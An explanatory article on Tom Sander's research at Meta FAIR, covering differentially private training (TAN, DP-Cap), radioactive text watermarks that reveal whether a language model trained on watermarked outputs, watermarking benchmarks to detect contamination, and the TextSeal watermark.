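# Tom Sander on watermarking AI outputs and radioactive watermarks

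## Who is Tom Sander, and how did he come from privacy to watermarking?

Tom Sander is a research scientist in Paris at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. He studies what machine-learning models retain of their training data and who can detect it. His early papers are about privacy, which aims to prevent anyone from detecting it. He later turned to watermarks, hidden signals that people put into text or images to recognise the material later, in some cases even after another model has trained on it. He did nearly all of this work with others, especially the watermarking researcher Pierre Fernandez, and the ideas and opinions in the joint papers belong to all of their authors.

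### Career

Sander entered École polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris, in 2018, and took a master's degree in mathematics for machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay in 2022. His first privacy paper, which was also his master's thesis, came from an internship at Meta from June to October 2022, according to a CV he wrote during his doctorate. He began the doctorate in March 2023 under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs the doctoral student. Alain Durmus advised him at École polytechnique. His advisers at Meta were first Alexandre Sablayrolles and Pierre Stock, and later Chuan Guo.

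Sander's CV lists privacy-preserving machine learning as the subject of his doctorate. The thesis he defended on 9 February 2026 has a broader title, "Data Tracing in Deep Learning for Privacy and Watermarking". He had been a full-time research scientist at FAIR since September 2025.

### Watermarks and the statistics of finding them

A language model reads and writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. A watermark is a hidden signal in a piece of content that a detector with the right information can find. In his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) adds that people should not notice the signal and that it should be robust. In text, the signal is typically a slight bias in the choice of tokens. A secret key, which is a private value, determines the pattern of the bias. The detector is a program that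 needs the key to score a text for that pattern.

A text's watermark score has to be compared with the scores that unmarked text gets by chance. If the key marks half of all tokens as favoured at each position, unmarked text contains about 50 favoured tokens in every 100. A 100-token text with 65 favoured tokens has a p-value of about 0.0018, which is the probability of a score at least this high if the watermark is absent. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. An operator who flags only texts with a p-value below 0.001 will wrongly flag at most about one unmarked text in a thousand, and will not flag the text with 65 favoured tokens.

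### Differential privacy

Models can memorise single items from their training data, such as a credit card number, and an attacker with access to the model may recover them. A milder attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular text or image was in the training data. Differential privacy guards against both by mathematically limiting how much one training example can change the outcome of training.

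Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single example, a randomised training procedure M, and any set O of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure, usually well below one divided by the number of examples. A smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, propose standard values of 1, 3, 5 and 8, which cover the range researchers usually consider. Leaving δ aside, including one example can make a given outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8.

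The standard way to train under this limit is DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters over and over to reduce its error on a small batch of examples, and DP-SGD changes what happens inside each step:

1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the N training examples enters with probability q = B/N, so the batch holds B examples on average.
2. For each example separately, compute the gradient, which tells how the error on that example changes with every parameter. If the gradient is longer than a fixed length C, clip it to C.
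3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
4. Update the parameters by a small move against this noisy average.

Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise masks what remains. An accounting procedure then computes ε for the whole run from q, σ, the number of steps S and the chosen δ.

### Cheap rehearsals for expensive training

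After the division by B, the noise in the average gradient has size σC/B, so a larger batch gives a cleaner update. A larger batch also draws each example more often, which weakens privacy, but under the usual accounting it does so less than lowering σ to get an equally clean update. So practitioners moved to enormous batches and long runs. These required a lot of computation, since DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, reproducing the best private result of the time took four days on 32 A100 processors, while a non-private run on the same hardware took a few hours. Finding good settings requires many runs, and almost nobody could do that when each run took so much computation.

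In *TAN Without a Burn* (2022), presented at ICML in 2023, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles found a way around this by separating how much privacy a training run uses up from how well the model learns under noise. Researchers had previously handled the two together.

For the privacy side they define a signal-to-noise ratio η by η² = q²S/(2σ²). Its inverse is the "total amount of noise", or TAN. As long as σ stays above about 2, the budget depends on almost nothing else:

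ε ≈ η² + 2η√(ln(1/δ)).

With η = 0.95 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, the value they used on ImageNet, this gives 0.90 + 7.12, or about 8. Under the formula, doubling the batch size while cutting the number of steps to a quarter leaves ε unchanged. When σ falls below 2, the approximation fails and the true ε rises sharply, which they call a "privacy wall".

Learning, unlike privacy, is affected by the noise in the average gradient at each step, which depends only on the ratio of σ to the batch size B. The compute-intensive reference run uses a batch of 16,384, σ = 2.5 and 72,000 steps. Dividing both B and σ by 128 gives a batch of 128 and a σ of about 0.02. The ratio is unchanged, so the model's updates contain the same amount of added noise, but the run processes 128 times fewer images. A σ of 0.02 is far too low for meaningful privacy, so the researcher uses small runs only to test learning rates and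 image augmentations, then launches a single full-size run that provides the privacy guarantee.

Small-batch runs do not exactly reproduce large-batch training. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, accuracy stayed nearly constant as batch size and noise grew together, but on ImageNet it fell linearly with the logarithm of the batch size. Sander and colleagues suspected that the natural randomness of small batches helps training, a question Sander returned to in a 2024 paper with Maxime Sylvestre and Durmus. The decline did little harm to the method because it was linear and the same settings worked best at every batch size they tried.

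This cut the computation by a factor of 128, from four days on 32 processors to under a day on one. Better settings raised private ImageNet accuracy to 36.1%. More small runs then suggested using fewer steps with bigger batches, and a final compute-intensive run, with a batch of 32,768 and 18,000 steps, reached 39.2% at ε = 8. The previous best was 32.4% as published and 30.2% when Sander and colleagues reproduced it, so the gain is about seven or nine points depending on the baseline. Non-private models trained from scratch on ImageNet reach 88%.

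The rehearsals run on the same examples with next to no protection, and the stated ε covers only the final run, which is a limitation for anyone with truly sensitive data. This is common practice, as the authors note. A hospital barred from any non-private training on its records would have to rehearse on a similar public dataset.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the compute needed for tuning. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) shrink the model, whereas TAN shrinks the batch. They find that a learning rate chosen on a narrow network carries over to a wide one only if the ratio of noise to signal matches in every layer.

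### Learning from captions

The TAN experiments also showed how much private training gains from more data. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images, with batch size, noise and steps fixed, cut ε from 150.3 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 59.9% to 74.0%. Each image entered fewer batches, so the same noise hid it better.

Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied this to internet-scale data in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*. They trained a model called DP-Cap on 233 million image-caption pairs from LAION-2B, a public dataset collected from the web, after removing near-duplicates and blurring faces. The model learns to write the caption from the image. The part of interest is its encoder, the half that turns an image into a list of numbers (a "representation") that other programs can build on.

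Captions suit private training because they are short summaries. Differential privacy lets a model learn only a little from each example, and a caption focuses that learning on the objects in a picture and how they relate. The previous best private model, ViP, learned by reconstructing hidden patches of images, so part of the little it could learn from each image was incidental detail. Captioning also works well with DP-SGD because each image-caption pair has its own error, and so its own gradient to clip. CLIP, the best-known method for learning from images and text together, scores each pair against the others in the batch, so no pair has a separate gradient.

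With σ/B held fixed, the captioning error followed the same curve at every batch size, without the decline in performance seen on ImageNet. Sander and his coauthors could therefore use batches of 1.3 million pairs, which reduced the noise in the average gradient to almost a tenth of ViP's. They do not know why captioning works with such large batches, and they list this as an open problem. They did trial runs with TAN and started from a model pre-trained on synthetic textures, which contain nobody's data. They also rewrote the gradient computation, which cut the estimated time to train the largest model on 128 processors from 61 days to 13.

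To test the encoder, they froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on top with ImageNet's labels. At ε = 8, the largest DP-Cap reached 65.8% accuracy, against 56.5% for ViP. Some of that gain comes from size, as the largest DP-Cap encoder has 407 million parameters and ViP's has 87 million. At ViP's size, DP-Cap scored 63.4%, while the same captioner trained without privacy reached 77.5%, so privacy still lowered accuracy by 14 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with TAN's 39.2%, because TAN's privacy guarantee covered ImageNet itself. DP-Cap's covers only the LAION pairs, and its final classifier was trained on ImageNet without privacy protection.

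An ε of 8 is a weak theoretical privacy guarantee, but Sander and colleagues point out that models with an ε as large as 100 have withstood privacy attacks in practice. They also trained at ε = 1, where accuracy with ten labelled images per category fell from 31.8% to 19.9%, still above ViP's 14.3% at ε = 8.

Private training also works for language models, but it has drawbacks. In September 2025, Google released a one-billion-parameter model trained privately from scratch at ε ≤ 2. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, rate it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, find that it and other privately trained models produce more false statements than their non-private counterparts.

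### From hiding traces to reading them

Differential privacy protects single records, but a model trained with it can still memorize text that recurs across many records. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi gave VaultGemma the first halves of passages that occur at least five times in a large public text collection. It completed 7.6% of them word for word, against 10.9% for a comparable non-private model. A watermark also relies on repetition, because one secret key leaves the same faint pattern in thousands of texts, none of which matters much alone.

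Others had already connected watermarks with privacy. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Tracing Data through Learning with Watermarking*, discusses how to gauge the privacy of a model that has no formal guarantee. One approach is to add barely visible "radioactive" marks to images. The marks pass from the data into the model and remain traceable even when only 1% of the training set carries them.

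Sander began working on watermarks while he was still working on privacy. In February 2024, a few days before the captioning paper appeared, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model trained on another model's watermarked text carries a detectable trace of the watermark.

He announced the result on Twitter on 26 February 2024, writing "OpenAI may secretly know that you trained on GPT outputs!" and adding that training on watermarked text "can be easily spotted". The method applies only to watermarked text, and the paper does not establish that OpenAI's text was watermarked. In slides for the NeurIPS conference that December, Sander and colleagues explained the motive for the work. They wrote that good training data for the later stages of building a model is expensive, and that some developers instead train on the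 outputs of a rival's model, which raises questions of intellectual property. They called whether "Bob" trained on the outputs of "Alice's" model "a very difficult question".

Sander's employer, Meta, calls tracking provenance (where a piece of content came from and whether a machine generated it) "more critical than ever" on the page for Meta Seal, its open-source family of watermarking tools. Sander is a core contributor to Meta Seal. No interviews or policy statements by him have turned up, so his own views are known only through his papers and their announcements.

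## How can watermarked text reveal what a language model was trained on?

The word "radioactivity", for training data that leaves a detectable trace in a model, comes from research on images. In *Radioactive data* (2020), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues compared their marks to the radioactive markers used in medicine. Sablayrolles later advised Sander, and Matthijs Douze co-authored the 2024 paper on text.

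Sablayrolles and colleagues wanted to know whether an image classifier had trained on a particular set of photographs. A classifier learns only what separates one category from another, so it would ignore an ordinary image watermark. They therefore made a mark that helps with the classification. For each category, they chose a random direction in the space of features, the numbers a neural network uses to pick an image's category. They then changed the pixels of that category's images very slightly so that their features moved in that direction. A classifier trained on these images ends up with category weights partly aligned with the chosen directions. Without such training, any alignment is due to chance and follows a known distribution, which gives a p-value. With 1% of the images marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

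Those marks had to be designed for tracing. Text watermarks are meant to help people recognise machine-written text, but they are also radioactive. A language model learns to predict the next token, so a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias in the choice of tokens.

### Alice, Bob and the green list

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, to which Sander and Fernandez contributed equally, presents the problem as a dispute between two developers. Alice runs a language model as an online service and watermarks everything it writes. Bob has fine-tuned his own model, meaning he took an existing model and trained it further on a smaller set of examples. Alice suspects that some of those examples came from her model, and she wants to use her secret key to find statistical evidence of this.

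Most of the experiments use the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It adds a few operations each time the model writes a token:

1. Take the watermark window, which is the last k tokens, and combine it with the secret key to compute a number.
2. Use that number to start a random generator, which selects a share γ of the vocabulary. These tokens form the green list, and the rest form the red list.
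3. Let the model give every token in the vocabulary a score, as usual, and add a bonus δ to the score of each green token.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and draw the next token.

The same window and key always produce the same green list, and changing the window produces an unrelated one. A single fixed list would distort the text badly. In their conference slides, Sander and colleagues compare this to writing about France without the word "France".

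In their main experiment, k is 2, γ is 0.25 and δ is 3. The bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by e³, or about 20. If a green token and a red one are equally likely to come next, the green one is chosen about 95% of the time with the bonus. If the model gives a red token a 99.9% probability, as it might for "Obama" after "Barack", that token is still chosen about 98% of the time. The watermark therefore acts mainly where several tokens are plausible, which limits the damage to the text.

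The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position in a text and counts how many tokens are on it. In T tokens of unmarked text, the count follows a binomial distribution with mean γT, and the distance from that mean in standard deviations is

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. In text of that length, 9 green tokens would be expected by chance, but the watermarked text has 28, which gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

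### Testing a model instead of a text

If only a small part of Bob's training data came from Alice, running her detector on text his model writes will rarely reveal it. The lists for different windows are unrelated, so a preference that Bob's model learned after one pair of tokens has no effect after another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about a billion possible pairs, and Alice's text in Bob's training set contains a tiny fraction of them, so most of what his model writes gives her detector no useful signal.

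How much better Alice can do depends on her access to Bob's model and her knowledge of the data. Sander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of each, which makes four settings. With open-model access, Alice can run the model and see its next-token predictions, for instance because Bob has published it. With closed-model access, she can only send it prompts and collect the answers. In the supervised case, she has kept all the text that her model wrote for Bob and knows that it contains whatever he used. In the unsupervised case, Bob used an anonymous account or hid behind other customers, and she doesn't know which texts he took. Sander and colleagues call the unsupervised case the most realistic.

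If the model is open, Alice can use what the paper calls reading mode, in which she passes watermarked text through Bob's model without generating any new text. At each position, she checks whether the token his model ranks as most likely to come next is on the green list for the preceding window. Her text recreates the contexts in which her watermark favoured certain tokens, which is where his model is most likely to have learned the preference. In the supervised case, she uses the texts she kept for Bob. Otherwise, she has her model generate new watermarked text of the kind he probably used, such as English instructions and answers. Bob's model has never trained on these new texts, but many short windows in them will also occur in his data.

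Alice can't use reading mode on a closed model, so she has to prompt it and score its answers. She can remove much of the noise with a filter that scores a token only if the window of tokens before it appears in her own watermarked text. In one supervised test, with 1% of Bob's data watermarked, the filter lowered the p-value after 75,000 tokens from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

### Small biases and false alarms

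The tests score far more tokens than ordinary watermark detection does, because a large sample makes a very faint bias detectable. The open-model tests scored 225,000 tokens. If γ = 0.25, a model not trained on watermarked text should predict about 56,250 green tokens out of that total, with a standard deviation of about 205. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires a count about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 57,130 green tokens, which is 25.4% of the total instead of 25%. In a text of 100 tokens, the same excess of 0.4 percentage points would be less than half a token.

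But any other source of bias becomes just as visible, so Alice could accuse an innocent Bob. Repetition is one such source. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a text that uses the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended counting each repeated sequence only once.

Another problem is that Alice tests a model by feeding it watermarked text, and the model may copy from that text. Suppose she feeds it "The weather is nice. The weather is nice." and "nice" is green after "weather is". After the second "The weather is", almost any language model will predict "nice", because the phrase has just occurred. The prediction counts as green even if the model never trained on Alice's text.

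De-duplication deals with both problems. The test scores each combination of window and token only once, and it skips any window that already appeared in the model's input. For an open model, that input is the earlier part of the same text, and for a closed model it is the prompt. The green count of a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text should then follow the binomial distribution, so Alice can compute a p-value from the formula without training a set of such models for comparison.

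Sander and colleagues checked this on a model fine-tuned only on unmarked text, for which p-values should average 0.5. When they scored distinct combinations but did not exclude copying, the closed-model test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, a false positive. With full de-duplication, the average was 0.42. For the open model, full de-duplication raised the average from 0.053 to 0.46. Both corrected averages are slightly below 0.5, perhaps because shorter sequences still overlap, but they are far too high to cause false alarms at the thresholds the paper uses. Some older schemes that mark text by swapping synonyms are unreliable at this scale. The official code for one of them returned a p-value of about 10⁻¹² on 1,000 lines of unmarked text.

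The guarantee also depends on how the watermark works. WaterMax, for example, has the model write several versions of a text and keeps one that already scores well on watermark detection. A later paper by Fernandez, Sander and others, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), explains why the reading-mode test fails there. A model that was never trained on the text, but predicts words similarly to the model that wrote it, will also predict green tokens more often than chance, purely because of how the text was selected.

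### The main experiment

In the main experiment, Alice's model was Llama-2-chat-7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Sander and colleagues gave it an instruction and three examples, and had it write new pairs of instructions and answers, 20 at a time. After cleaning, they had 100,000 pairs, or about 14 million tokens. They made six training sets of this size, in which 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100% of the pairs were watermarked, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-1-7B on each. They chose Llama-1 as Bob's model because it had been trained on different data from Llama-2, so any resemblance to Alice's model would not come from the original training data.

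The watermark had little effect on how useful the data was, so Bob would have had no reason to notice it. The fine-tuned models all averaged between 15.5 and 15.9 across four benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics and coding, whether or not their data was watermarked.

The table gives the average result in each setting, together with the smallest watermarked share for which the paper reports strong evidence.

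| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked |
| Closed model | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked | p about 10⁻⁵ with 10% watermarked |

The closed, unsupervised result is the least reliable of the four. In a separate comparison with 10% watermarked data and 1.5 million generated tokens, the p-value averaged 10⁻⁵·² with the filter, but the worst of ten runs gave 10⁻²·⁴, or about 0.004. That might justify further investigation, but it would be weak evidence for a public accusation. The test is much stronger when Alice has access to the model. With the same share of watermarked data and 250,000 tokens, the p-value averaged 10⁻¹² in the open-model test and 10⁻³ in the closed-model test. The open-model test is also easier for Alice to run, because she can pass a million tokens through the model in about two hours on one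 processor, while the closed-model test takes about 10,000 queries to Bob's service.

All these figures average the logarithm of the p-value over repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model on different text. Sander and colleagues did not retrain Bob's model many times because that would have taken too much computation, so the spread they report does not include variation between training runs. They also warn that the 5% threshold depends on the watermark and on how Bob trains the model.

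### Could Alice do without a watermark?

Membership inference, the obvious alternative, needs no watermark. A model tends to predict text from its training set unusually well, so Alice can measure how well Bob's model predicts the saved texts that her model generated for him. She can then compare the results, adjusted for each text's complexity, with those for new texts from her model that he cannot have used.

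Membership inference works very well if Bob's model is open and Alice knows exactly which texts he used. Sander and colleagues obtained p-values around 10⁻³⁰ in that setting, so a watermark adds little there. The test becomes weaker as Alice's records include more texts that Bob never trained on, because these dilute the difference. In the experiment, it stopped giving strong evidence once the texts he had used made up less than about 2% of her records. With 5% of Bob's training data watermarked, reading mode still gave an average p-value of 10⁻⁵·⁸ when those texts made up 0.1% of her records.

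For a company with millions of users, 0.1% is more realistic than 2%. Membership inference would also require Alice to store everything her model writes, while a watermark requires only the key and some new text.

### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

The trace becomes stronger the more closely Bob's model fits his data. Sander and colleagues measured this with fully watermarked training data and only 10,000 scored tokens. The usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², and a rate ten times higher gave 10⁻⁵⁸. One pass through the data gave 10⁻²¹, and three passes gave 10⁻³³. Q-LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, weakened the evidence to a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. Model size mattered much less. The result was nearly the same whether Bob's model had 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and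 Fernandez, whose thesis retells this work, lists p-values between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻³³ for teacher models of 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

Training on watermarked text was also detectable when that text was mixed with human writing. When 10% of the training data was watermarked and people wrote the rest, the p-value was 10⁻³², compared with 10⁻¹⁵ when the rest was unmarked text from Alice's model. Sander and his coauthors guess that human text interferes less with what the model learns from the watermarked text because the two share fewer short sequences.

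Training on watermarked text is easier to detect when the watermark window is short. In a closed-model test with fully watermarked data and 30,000 scored tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two, and only 0.04 for four. The watermark in the training texts themselves was about equally easy to detect with windows of two and four tokens, so a watermark that works well for recognising machine-written text may be nearly useless for tracing it through training. Longer sequences repeat less often in Bob's data, so his model memorises fewer of them. There are also many more possible windows, so the ones Alice scores are less likely to be ones he trained on. Very short windows bias the text, however, so the main experiment's two-token window is a compromise.

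Alice also has to guess roughly what kind of text Bob used. In another experiment, Bob's model trained on watermarked continuations of English Wikipedia articles, and Alice scored its answers in five languages. English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, French about 10⁻⁸, German 10⁻⁴ and Catalan 10⁻², presumably because these languages share fewer and fewer short sequences with the English training text. If she doesn't know the language, she can test several and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard formula for pooling independent tests. Here the combined value was still below 10⁻⁵⁰ despite the weaker results.

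Bob could also weaken the trace afterward by training the model further on human-written text, although this did not remove it in the paper's test.

The experiments cover the two main families of watermark, both of which derive their pattern from a window of preceding tokens. The second, Gumbel-max, showed the same decline with longer windows. Sander and colleagues expect other window-based schemes to be radioactive too. They did not test schemes that mark the meaning of a text or use a fixed sequence of keys. For one of the fixed-sequence schemes, the only way to get a p-value is to repeat the test with random keys, and establishing a value of 10⁻¹⁰ would take about ten billion repetitions. Both models tested date from 2023, but in *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) detected three different watermarks in a newer model that had trained on marked text.

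### What Alice can accuse Bob of

A low p-value is evidence that Bob's model trained on text carrying Alice's watermark, but not of how he got that text. The paper's formal definition also covers only training. Alice's model is "α-radioactive" for a given test if the test can reject, with a p-value below α, a hypothesis that holds whenever Bob's model did not train on her model's outputs.

Bob may have paid for Alice's service and deliberately copied its answers, against her terms of use. He may also have hired people to write examples by hand, some of whom used a chatbot without telling him. Sander and colleagues mention this possibility, citing a 2023 study that found crowd workers widely used language models for writing tasks. Text that other people generated with Alice's model and posted online could also reach Bob's training set without his knowledge.

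If Alice gave each customer text with a different message in its watermark, she might learn which account Bob's training text came from. In one experiment, Sander and his colleagues used watermarks that carried a binary message of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and recovered part of the message from the text that Bob's model wrote. They recovered more of it correctly when the message was short and a larger share of the training text was watermarked. Alice would still need other evidence, such as her service's records, to show that Bob was behind the account and knew what he was training on.

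## Can the method catch leaked benchmarks and copied models?

Sander and his coauthors have applied radioactivity to two problems. One is benchmark contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. The other is distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. The publisher of a benchmark knows which text to test for, and the developer of the suspect model may be willing to help. A company that suspects a rival of distillation usually doesn't know which text the rival trained on and can't count on the rival's help.

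### Watermarking a benchmark before release

People write most benchmark questions, so the questions carry no watermark. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) propose that the publisher add one by having a language model rephrase every question before release. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the green-list watermark and gave each benchmark its own key. The watermark had a two-token window, half the vocabulary on the green list and a bonus δ of up to 4. One science question became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens are green.

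Anyone who has the key and an open model can later run reading mode on the published questions. For a closed model, the developer can run the test and report the p-value next to the benchmark score.

The rephrased questions have to be as hard as the originals. Three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters scored about the same on both versions of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and ranked in the same order even when 80% of the tokens were green. On a 5,000-question sample of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest model's score rose from 38% to 42%. Rephrasing without a watermark had the same effect, so the watermark did not cause the increase.

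To test detection, Sander and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. In 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps, they replaced the usual batch of text with one containing all the questions and answers from three watermarked benchmarks. They then measured accuracy using different wording around each question than in training.

| Repetitions | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
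|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5%, p = 0.5 | 29.4%, p = 0.5 | 30.6%, p = 0.13 |
| 4 | 57.9%, p = 10⁻³ | 32.4%, p = 0.06 | 35.7%, p = 10⁻⁵·⁷ |
| 8 | 63.0%, p = 10⁻⁵·⁵ | 39.3%, p = 10⁻⁴·⁵ | 40.8%, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | 71.7%, p < 10⁻¹² | 54.3%, p < 10⁻¹² | 54.0%, p < 10⁻¹² |

When the leak raised a score by about ten points, the evidence was strong on every benchmark. For gains of three to five points, the strength of the evidence depended on the benchmark's length. ARC-Challenge has only 64,000 tokens, too few for a clear result after four repetitions, while the MMLU sample has 325,000.

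The p-value follows the inflation of the score more closely than it does the number of repetitions. Models with 135 million, 360 million and one billion parameters needed 16, 8 and 4 repetitions respectively to gain about six points on the MMLU sample, and all three then had p-values of around 10⁻⁵. This suits a publisher, who mainly cares whether the score is genuine.

Short benchmarks also reverse the 2024 finding that a shorter watermark window makes training easier to detect. After 16 repetitions of ARC-Easy, a two-token window gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹ and a one-token window about 10⁻²⁶. De-duplication left 47,000 tokens to score with the longer window and only 28,000 with the shorter one.

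The paper makes a common mistake in describing the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that a model is uncontaminated. At a threshold of 10⁻³, a publisher who tests hundreds of uncontaminated models could easily accuse one by chance, so they should use a much lower threshold.

The method cannot help with benchmarks that are already public. Sander and colleagues designed it to detect accidental leaks, and they acknowledge that a developer trying to cheat could evade it.

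### A rival method and its criticism

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) starts from the same idea but tests for the leak differently. The publisher has a model write several watermarked versions of each question, each with a different key, then releases one version and keeps the others secret. A model that never trained on the released version should not predict it better than the secret ones. For each question, the test compares how well the suspect model predicts the released version to how well it predicts the secret versions on average.

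This requires access to the probabilities the model gives to each token, but it works with less exposure than Sander's team tested. Rastogi and colleagues further trained an existing one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens, in which each question appeared only once, and obtained p-values between 7 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁶ on four benchmarks.

The STAMP paper criticizes the radioactivity test for needing repeated questions and strong watermarks, which distort the wording more. The test also needs the suspect model to share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with the model that rephrased the questions. In the paper's own comparison, with four repetitions and a δ of 2, the radioactivity test gave p-values of 0.61 on ARC-Challenge and 0.13 on MMLU, too high to show that either benchmark had leaked, while STAMP's p-values were too small to report.

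The tokenizer criticism is sound. Sander and colleagues list the same limitation and suggest scoring only the tokens that both vocabularies share, but all their experiments used one tokenizer. The criticism about repetition is overstated. Rastogi and colleagues write that the radioactivity test needs around 16 repetitions, but with a δ of 4 it gave low p-values after four repetitions on two of the three benchmarks. Their comparison used a weaker watermark and probably shorter benchmarks, since their main experiment took only 1,000 questions from each. Still, STAMP looks like the better test for a weakly marked benchmark that leaks only a few times.

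Both methods depend on rewriting text without damaging it. In December 2025, Fernandez, Sander and others reported that rephrasing works well for open-ended prose such as books, but much less well for code, where a small change can break a program and there are fewer ways to write the same thing. Surprisingly, smaller models did better than larger ones at watermarking code.

A similar problem had already appeared in the benchmark experiments, where the eight-billion-parameter model spoiled some of the mathematics questions. A 70-billion-parameter model fixed some of these failures, but it needed a δ of 8 to reach the share of green tokens that the smaller model reached with a δ of 2. A larger model may be more certain of its next token, so that the watermark has less influence on which token it picks.

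### How TextSeal marks text

A company that wants to trace copies of its model has to watermark everything the model writes, so even a small loss of quality matters. The green-list watermark changes the model's probabilities. TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues released in May 2026, builds on the Gumbel-max sampling method that Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed in 2023, which leaves those probabilities intact.

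A language model normally draws its next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Gumbel-max replaces the random draw with numbers that only the holder of the key can reproduce:

1. Use the secret key and the watermark window to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate token.
2. Raise each R to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token.
3. Choose the token with the highest result.

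Suppose one candidate token has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, and a second has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.410, so the second token is chosen although it is less probable.

Another window would give different values of R, and over many windows the first token would be chosen 60% of the time. This is because the token with the highest R^(1/p) also has the lowest −ln(R)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. The rates add up to 1, so each token's event comes first with probability p.

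Tokens chosen this way tend to have a high R. The detector recomputes R for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. In the example, the chosen token adds 1.20, while the other would have added 0.69. The total for unmarked text follows a known distribution, which the detector uses to compute the p-value.

With plain Gumbel-max, the same prompt always produces the same answer, and a recurring window can trap the model in a loop. TextSeal therefore picks one of two keys at random for each token, using the second key 10% of the time by default. The detector cannot determine which key produced a token, so it scores the token under both and combines the scores with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. By the authors' calculation, this preserves about 91% of the z-score of a single-key test. An even split would preserve 71%, and the detector would need twice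 as much text to compensate.

The second addition is entropy weighting. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Like the green list, Gumbel-max has little influence where only one token is plausible, so scoring such tokens mostly adds noise. TextSeal runs a small model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position, then gives uncertain positions up to ten times the weight of certain ones. With a compressed model of 0.8 billion parameters, this lowered the median p-value from 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·². The 27-billion-parameter model that generated the text gave 10⁻⁸·², but took 35 times as much memory.

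The third addition finds marked passages inside longer documents, such as a few generated paragraphs in a human-written report. A document of 12,000 tokens has about 72 million possible passages. TextSeal checks only about 730 overlapping stretches, with lengths of 64 tokens, 128, 256 and so on, and then corrects the p-value for the number of stretches it tried. Sander and colleagues hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document failed once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens, while the search still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000. The search became unreliable when they split the 400 tokens into five pieces.

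### Detection, quality and cost

The main comparison is with SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini. On 400-token answers to everyday questions, TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text at every level of variety in the answers. The comparison used a standard statistical test to detect SynthID-Text. Google's researchers also proposed a trained detector, but Sander and colleagues could not reproduce its results and object that it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate. It is therefore unknown whether TextSeal would still be easier to detect if SynthID-Text used its best detector.

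Short answers remain difficult to detect. In a separate test in five languages, where answers averaged about 150 tokens, TextSeal detected 63.3% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

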